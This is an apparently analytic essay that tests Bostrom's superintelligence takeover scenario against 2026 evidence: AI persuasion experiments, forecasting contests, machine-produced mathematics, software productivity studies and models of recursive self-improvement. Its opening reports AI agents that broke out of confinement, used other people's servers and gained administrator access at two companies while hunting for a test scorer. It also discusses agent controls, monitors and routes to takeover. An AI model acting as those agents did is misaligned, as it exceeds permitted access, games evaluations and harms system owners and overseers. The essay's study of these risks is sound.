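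Defenders can use AI too, which supports Davis's side, though his comparison leaves it out. Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the attack. Bostrom measured the hacking superpower against the opposing security experts, so the standard rises if they have models nearly as good as the attacker's. AISI's ranges test only the attacker. But Hugging Face's trouble with the commercial models shows that a defender can have the right tools and still find that they don't work when most needed.

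There is evidence that better controls on agents would help too. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its public coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than one percent of the earlier level. It also says a second model checking each risky action would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are the company's own results and concern agents that overreach while doing a task. The controls don't protect against someone who runs a model without them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

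### From access to control

AI agents have hacked their way out of confinement without being superintelligent. Brooks's charge of magic doesn't apply, because investigators can describe every important step the agents took. The agents made some progress towards three of the four things that Bostrom said a machine could gain by hacking.

| What hacking could bring | What the agents had in July 2026 | How it ended |
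|---|---|---|
| Escape | Access to the public internet | OpenAI blocked it from 20 July |
| Computing power | Use of Hugging Face's servers and of a rented cloud machine belonging to somebody else | Hugging Face and the cloud provider shut them out on 13 July |
| Money | None that they were looking for | |
| Control of infrastructure | Administrator access to parts of two companies' systems | Both companies rebuilt the affected machines |

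The agents held all of this for days, and most of it only until somebody noticed. They also ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. Access to somebody's server does not guarantee the specialised hardware that a large model needs. To outlast its makers, a machine would have to find such hardware and keep using it without the owner noticing the load. It would then face physical resistance again, because data centres have owners who pay for the electricity and can cut it off.

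Hugging Face's success doesn't settle whether people would win a real contest. By the time it shut the agents out, most of them had already stopped for some other reason. Those that remained weren't trying to stay, and had no purpose beyond passing a test. None of the agents had a plan for using their access beyond searching for clues about a scorer. Nobody has yet seen how long a capable group of agents could hold on to a network if it tried to, while defenders worked to remove it.

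Bostrom can reply that a superintelligence would have larger goals and hide better, and the trend in AISI's measurements gives him some reason to expect the skill to keep growing. His critics can answer that breaking into a company takes different abilities from running it, and that a machine would still need people like Brooks's tradespeople to keep the equipment working.

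## Persuasion and forecasting: power over people and events

A machine that breaks into a server still has to deal with people, who can refuse its requests and change their plans once they notice it. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to overcome them through social manipulation and strategizing, two of the superpowers he describes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that machines will become much better than people at either. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI wouldn't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and used simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

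They think that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster or persuader can remove, however intelligent, and that trained people are already close to that limit. An election depends partly on events that nobody can foresee, and most people guard their own interests even when a stranger argues well. In chess, by contrast, the best humans turned out to be far from the limit, so machines could greatly surpass them.

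This is a better argument than Brooks's reminder that everything has limits, because it specifies where the limits are, and experiments can test it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says both predictions are already false or soon will be. The evidence so far is more favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor than this reply suggests, though it does show that machines can be very persuasive.

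### Chatbots against champions

Two large studies in 2025 found that a conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Among about 2,300 Americans, likely Trump voters moved roughly 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, which is more than video advertisements usually achieve. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points. In *Science*, a team led by Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford and AISI, reported tests of 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference.

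Neither study compared AI with expert persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the change in rating, in percentage points, compared with people who chatted to a model about a non-political topic.

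| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, a gain that could be due to chance, and was still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's. Among participants who had initially opposed the proposal, 48%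 of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unpolitical chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1. However, participants were giving away money a researcher had just given them, which is easier than giving away savings.

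### Saying more in a quarter of an hour

Davis thought a master manipulator would need a good understanding of morality. The AI may have one, but that doesn't seem to be why it beat the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 behind to 1.6 ahead).

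The researchers think the machine is more persuasive at full speed because it gives more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness across the groups. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the study's figures imply that the coached debaters made only about five such claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed machine.

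The result bears on Davis's argument with MIRI about speed. Davis said that running faster only saves time, but a listener who gives everyone the same fifteen minutes will hear far more from a faster speaker. So speed alone can lift a persuader from about the level of a champion debater to above it. The gain is limited, however. Tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 added about 4 points, and tripling it again would require the listener to read more than a hundred. The result does not suggest that a machine could see into people's minds and make them believe anything.

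More worryingly, false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell the difference. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. In the 2025 *Science* study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that cared only about winning would probably accept the lower accuracy.

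### Ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

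If a tenth of a country's adults had one such conversation and the participants' results carried over, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first, but by only 0.2 several months later. That could decide a close election, especially if the conversations took place the week before. But points on an opinion scale don't translate directly into votes, and the other side can use the same model. It would also be hard to get millions of people to discuss policy with a stranger for 14 minutes without paying them. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, which matters because hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week.

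These experiments do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because no participant was asked to act against their own interests. Giving 20 pence to a children's charity costs the donor something, but few donors would feel cheated. People do sometimes resist a machine when more is at stake, as when the volunteer in AISI's test refused the harmful code.

The prediction is less comforting than it looks, however, because a limit on how persuasive AI can be in one conversation doesn't limit how many conversations it can have. The prediction compares AI with trained people, and trained swindlers already persuade some of their targets to act against their own interests. If one person in 200 fell for a certain trick, a swindler who talked to 20 people a day would find a victim every ten days on average. An equally skilled program that held 2,000 conversations at once would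 find about ten in an afternoon. Bostrom's machine needs only one helper to mix its vials, and in July a few owners of private datasets gave OpenAI's agents the access they asked for.

### What a good forecast is worth

People who run forecasting contests often use the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines it as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

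If an event's true chance is $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the expected score is

$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$

The first term is the irreducible error, which remains even for someone who knows the exact odds. The second is the forecaster's own error. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and expects to score 0.21, while one who says 60% expects 0.22. Knowing the exact odds therefore improves the expected score by only 0.01 over a guess that was off by ten percentage points.

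Such a small edge is also hard to detect. The perfect forecaster beats the other by 0.07 when the event happens but loses by 0.13 when it doesn't, because it was more confident that the event would happen. A contest would need about 340 such independent questions before the expected lead was twice its standard error, a common rough test for telling skill from luck.

The formula supports Narayanan and Kapoor, with the qualification that the chance $p$ depends on what a forecaster could know. An election that looks like a 70% chance to somebody who reads the newspapers may look like 95% to somebody who has also read every local poll, and the irreducible part then falls from 0.21 to about 0.05. A machine that finds more information can therefore lower the limit itself. Nobody knows how far this could go. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*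 cites a 2015 study in which "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. But the article also points out that weather forecasts become random after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and more reading can't change that.

### Bots against professionals

The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post about the institute's own test. Several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than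 with AI being better.

The superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the test compared constantly improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people working mostly alone, when superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts in teams and update them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' services, but Narayanan and Kapoor had also specified teams. Good Judgment also suspects that some machines copied market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had almost perfectly matched the prices it was shown.

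In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined how much forecasters had added to those prices. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had been settled, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. That lead of 0.0173 equals the penalty for missing the true odds by about 13 percentage points on every question. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did demonstrably worse than the price they had been shown, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing better, and both had seen the prices. The machines may have matched the best people on this test, but on market questions the best people aren't far above the crowd.

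Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. They also keep answers from leaking into a model's research, which could happen in several earlier studies that claimed parity, because they tested models on events that had already happened. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly puts a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In the latest season they scored −0.26, which is nowhere near a significant difference (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

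On 5 September 2026 an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to everyone. Other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast such things as the oil price and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winner and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, the questions cover only about four months, and luck also affects the results. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that people took the first two places in the spring cup.

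Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, since the bots have matched trained people but not outperformed them. But a machine that was about to overtake people would also match them first. If the bots' score stays around zero for several years, that will be good evidence that trained people were near the limit, but if it climbs well above zero, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong. The change from spring to summer was too small to show which is happening.

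AI forecasters are far cheaper than human ones, even without being more accurate. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes a bot that read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. As with persuasion, the AI's advantage comes mostly from processing more material.

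Trading returns give a rough measure of how much this forecasting ability is worth. FutureSearch bets where its AI's forecasts differ from the market's, and its $100,000 grew by 6% between June and September. A developer at another forecasting company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in the history of the market he used, and such a lucky result is poor evidence of how well a method works. Bostrom's machine could earn some money this way, but a 6% return in a few months wouldn't be enough to give it control of the world.

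### Opponents who notice

A strategist has to predict what would happen under each of several plans, and AI systems seem to be weaker at this than at predicting what will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters in 2026, and were preparing a better test.

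Forecasting also differs from strategy because the events in a tournament don't react to the forecasts. A bot's entry in the Metaculus Cup doesn't change the price of oil. But a government that learns of a plan to weaken it will respond, possibly in a way it never has before, and records of past cases are then little help in predicting what it will do. A strategist must also see what others have missed. Good Judgment reports that when the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions, the system only matched the market, partly because it had relied heavily on the market's own estimates.

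Board games with negotiation come somewhat closer to what Bostrom had in mind. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero entered an anonymous online league for Diplomacy, a game in which players make and break alliances, and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and a small board, and the other players couldn't turn to outside authorities for help. AI systems remain largely untested at strategy over months against alert opponents who can change the rules.

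The persuasion experiments had no alert opponents either. The participants had agreed to the conversation, and no rival later told them what the AI had left out. A society that knows a machine is trying to influence it can expose the machine's false claims, answer them with models of its own, or require people to prove who they are before they post. Telling people that a message is AI-generated may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive. But a newspaper investigation into who is sending a million messages is a much stronger defence than a label on one of them.

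For now, persuasive AI is most likely to give power to the people who own it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a campaign can use the best models, the companies that build them can decide which positions the models will argue for. Such a company could tilt a close election even if its model had no goals of its own, and voters would have a hard time noticing which arguments were missing.

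## Mathematics, software and AI research: how much output follows from faster thinking

Mathematicians can prove theorems by thought alone, whereas persuaders need listeners and forecasters have to wait for events. Thinking makes up nearly all of the work in mathematics and a large share of it in programming. These fields should therefore show how much output faster thinking produces when hardly any physical work slows it down. They also bear directly on recursive self-improvement, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics, programming and experiments on computers.

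### Seven hundred manuscripts

Tier 4, the hardest section of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, consists of research-level problems with known answers. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. It had corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems between the two results, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the errors can't explain most of the rise.

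Open problems are a harder test, since nobody can look up the answer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, described ten results on long-standing problems. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, nearly all by an unreleased model, and sorted them into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Most of the others prove or disprove something general. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the best-known claims, including a proof of the Unique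 Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

Mathematicians have confirmed very little of this so far. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Leech and his co-authors consider repairs normal in research mathematics. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but hasn't endorsed the findings. Experts usually take months or years to review a major result.

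Lean, a programming language for proofs, can shorten that work because a computer checks every step of a proof written in it. About 42% of the main results come with such a check. But the check doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. If someone accidentally includes an assumption that is never true, Lean will accept a proof of anything. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched. Checking a statement and its definitions takes much less time than checking a long proof, so these results should get through review much faster than the rest.

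The computing was cheap. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives OpenAI's figure of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for an average result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000, excluding failures. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, 4,000 attempts for 372 results puts the price of each result at about $1,100 to $11,000, still far less than a mathematician's annual salary. Some results probably cost much more. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas and then spent some $15 million on computing to claim a solution in September. OpenAI denies the allegations.

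Human understanding has become the scarce resource. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (ACS, 2026) quotes a senior academic who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have sent it "straight into the bin". That is a serious problem for mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true and what else follows from it. It would be less of a problem for a machine that needed the theorem for its own purposes, since it could use the result as soon as Lean had accepted the proof.

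Mathematics is therefore the clearest case against the idea that friction slows everything down. But a theorem seldom gives whoever proves it much power. A fast method for factoring large numbers would, because much of the world's encryption depends on nobody having one, but none of the widely reported results provides such a method. The machine proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, if it holds up, even supports Brooks's point that nothing is without limit. Together with the standard assumption that P and NP differ, the conjecture implies that for a range of optimisation problems no efficient program can guarantee better approximate answers than known methods do.

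### From code to customers

A program needs more than correct reasoning, because somebody also has to fit it into other software, approve it, release it and find users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They knew when each developer had started using AI tools and compared each with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year.

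The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added and 180% with all three. The table shows how much of the increase remained at each later stage.

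| Measure | Level with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for colleagues to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of these increases may reflect a burst of work that would have happened anyway. But such a burst should have raised releases too, so it explains the overall pattern less well than it explains the individual increases.

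Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that machine output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that one can't replace the other at all. Suppose that a stage of production combines code $X$ with human effort $H$, such as reviewing and testing, and that the two have equal weight. With that elasticity, output is

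$Y = \left(\frac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \frac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$

If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and any code beyond that adds almost nothing. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling under any weights, and raising that ceiling takes either more human effort or a machine that can do the human part.

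The remaining losses came after release. More new apps appeared on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat more on Google Play, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't rise on any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need more time to discover them. Faster programming also doesn't give people more time to use apps.

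The study is good evidence about how quickly AI will make software companies richer, but weaker evidence about Bostrom's machine, which could write programs for its own use and wouldn't need customers. It also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, the nearest ordinary equivalent.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests that colleagues had accepted. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

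By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. This 2.09-fold increase partly reflects changes that affected everybody at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers with others at the company in the same months, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. That figure is uncertain, because two stricter methods gave smaller effects that could have been due to chance. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising for months, and the effect was clear only in newer code.

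The researchers checked whether engineers had gamed the target. Pull requests had become larger, so engineers weren't simply splitting their work, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. These findings don't show whether the extra code was worth having.

Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled each reviewer's load. The company dealt with this mainly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote fewer comments when they did review, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to about a fifth.

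The share of changes that engineers later had to undo didn't rise, so the company doesn't seem to have suffered immediate harm. But counting reversals wouldn't reveal slow damage, such as code that nobody will understand well enough to change in two years. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, because few companies are as keen on AI or provide it as generously.

The case is evidence against treating human review as a fixed limit, since managers can largely remove it within a year if they want to. But review was also a safeguard. In AISI's test, for example, the volunteer refused the harmful code. A company that lets AI systems approve other AI systems' work gets its software sooner but loses some of that protection.

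### Why firms have been slow

Most companies have seen much less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Among American firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

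This kind of delay is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Laboratory progress can be very fast, but the pace of adoption depends on how quickly organisations change their habits, rules and division of labour. Their best-known example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with it, and took decades to redesign their buildings and working methods around electricity. Brooks bases his long time scales for deployment on similar history. If AI follows the same course, people will have years to notice its dangers and respond.

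Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the opposing argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks firms have to reorganise around today's systems because those systems can do only parts of a job. A system that could do the whole job, which he calls a "drop-in remote worker", could read the company's documents, join its meetings and adapt to the firm as a new employee does. Firms would then avoid the reorganisation that delayed the use of earlier AI, and adoption could come suddenly.

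The software company's experience partly supports each side. It handed the slowest stage of its work to a machine within months, as Aschenbrenner would expect. But it had every advantage and still needed ten months to reach its target, and it got little from AI in its older code. Most firms have a great deal of old code and old procedures. The electric motor is a slightly misleading comparison because a motor can't help to redesign the factory. A machine that can should shorten the delay, though regulators, trade unions and managers who like things as they are would still be obstacles.

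If Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has an exception, it is probably AI research, which slow adoption by customers wouldn't necessarily slow. Companies that build AI systems can use them the day they finish them, without having to persuade anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own programmers grew 100-fold in six months.

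### What a better algorithm can't replace

Even a laboratory that adopts its own AI immediately may run short of something other than thought. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that a machine can't improve itself very far by rewriting its own algorithms. He took Bostrom's equation for takeoff but let the difficulty of improvement rise with intelligence, just as the effort does:

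$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{aI + b}{cI + d}$

As $I$ becomes large, the growth rate approaches $a/c$. The machine keeps improving at a steady pace, and there is no explosion.

To find out whether difficulty would rise, Benthall examined prediction, which he considered part of any intelligence. A machine that predicts by the rules of probability starts with assumptions, called a prior, and updates them as data comes in. It could try to improve in four ways.

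- It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact.
- A faster method helps until the machine reaches the limits of its hardware.
- It can't choose a better prior except by luck, because any good reason for changing its assumptions would have to come from data.
- More informative data would help without any obvious limit, but the machine has to get it from the outside world.

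Benthall concluded that hardware and data would decide the matter. He admitted that his argument wasn't decisive and recommended that people worried about AI pay more attention to who controls data.

He was right that the first two improvements have limits, but he didn't estimate how far away those limits were. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 in seven years, so there was evidently a lot of room for improvement. A gain that large from algorithms alone would be more than enough to change which company, or which machine, was ahead.

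The claim about data has held up better, though Benthall didn't consider one exception. In mathematics and programming, a computer can produce its own data, because it can attempt a proof or a program and check whether it works. AI has improved fastest in these fields. A computer can't check a drug for lung disease that way. Some AI researchers go further than Benthall. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, thinks that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", since developers have learned to choose better text and set better exercises. If he is right, the factor of 700 partly supports Benthall.

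### Who is doing the research?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also found no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress. This finding is more credible than the first because Anthropic has less to gain from it.

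Nearly all the other published figures come from the companies too, or from workers judging their own productivity.

| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as judges |
| Code added per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Anthropic's own records |
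| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic's own test |
| Gain in productivity from Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic's engineers, about themselves |
| Gain in productivity from AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers, about themselves, in a METR survey |

The figure for code is the least informative. In Demirer's study, lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level while releases rose to 1.3 times, so eight times as much code could bring only a small gain in useful research. Workers' estimates of their own productivity aren't reliable either. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster.

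### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors tried to calculate whether AI contributes enough to research for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It is a weaker condition than Good's intelligence explosion, and it can end.

The calculation models a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. The researchers estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The loop could sustain itself if those seven points were enough to triple research effort again, which would require each point to raise effort by about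 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they took the Anthropic engineers' fourfold gain and divided it among the 16 points by which Claude had improved since February 2025, when they assumed the gain was about nothing. The rate $r$ per point is given by

$(1+r)^{16} = 4$

so $r$ is about 9%. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

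The fourfold gain is very likely too high, as the researchers say. A gain on engineering tasks overstates the gain in research, because research also needs computing. If engineers had reported a twofold gain, $r$ would be about 4%. Correcting these overestimates would strengthen the conclusion.

Others make it less safe. The researchers' own list of estimates includes one that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every part of the process is counted. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If AI had multiplied engineers' productivity by 1.1 over the first eight points and by 3.6 over the next eight, the total gain would still be about fourfold, but the recent rate would be about 17% per point.

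The study doesn't show that the loop is weak, only that the public evidence can't place it far above or far below the threshold. That is much closer to the threshold than most critics in 2014 would have expected, but well short of what Bostrom described. Anthropic's failure to find a sustained doubling suggests that the loop was still below the threshold in the summer of 2026.

### Bottlenecks that pass and bottlenecks that last

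Delays and losses affect the loop of AI self-improvement differently. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models an improvement that must go through training, testing and release before it helps with the next one. This process takes time, some of the gain may be lost during it, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

A simplified version shows why the difference matters. Suppose that each improvement makes possible another one $g$ times as large, after a delay $\tau$. If $g$ is less than 1, the improvements add up to

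$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$

times the first, however short the delay. Walsh's series, which never gets beyond double the starting level, is the case where $g$ is one half. If $g$ is more than 1, improvements keep growing, and the delay only determines how fast. At $g = 1.2$, ten rounds make each improvement about six times as large as the first. That takes less than a year if a round takes a month, and a decade if it takes a year. A laboratory that cuts its testing time in half will therefore speed up a loop that is already growing, but it can't rescue one that is dying out.

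Human review of code looks like a temporary bottleneck, because one company largely removed it. The need for chips looks more lasting, because a laboratory can't test an idea about training large models without running experiments, and some better algorithms only help when the model is large. An AI with excellent ideas might therefore still have to wait for computers. Building more of them takes factories, electricity and permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

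Progress can also accelerate temporarily, which the researchers call a "growth spurt". If two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, training becomes twice as efficient. Efficiency then stops improving until AI can help with the other process. Someone who saw only the rising curve during the spurt might mistake it for the start of an explosion.

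Experiments inside the laboratories could tell these cases apart. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. If doubling the researchers without adding computing achieved almost nothing extra, a million artificial researchers wouldn't achieve much either until somebody built more data centres. If progress nearly doubled, thinking would be the scarce input, and AI can supply a great deal of it. No company has published such an experiment. In software, it will matter whether releases and use begin to catch up with code as machines take over reviewing and testing. The effect on releases had already grown from 10% with autocomplete to 30% with all three kinds of tool.

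The acceleration might also be limited to tasks where a computer can check the answer, while medicine, management and politics hardly change. AI would then lack most of the superpowers Bostrom described. Hacking is an exception, since an intruder also gets quick feedback.
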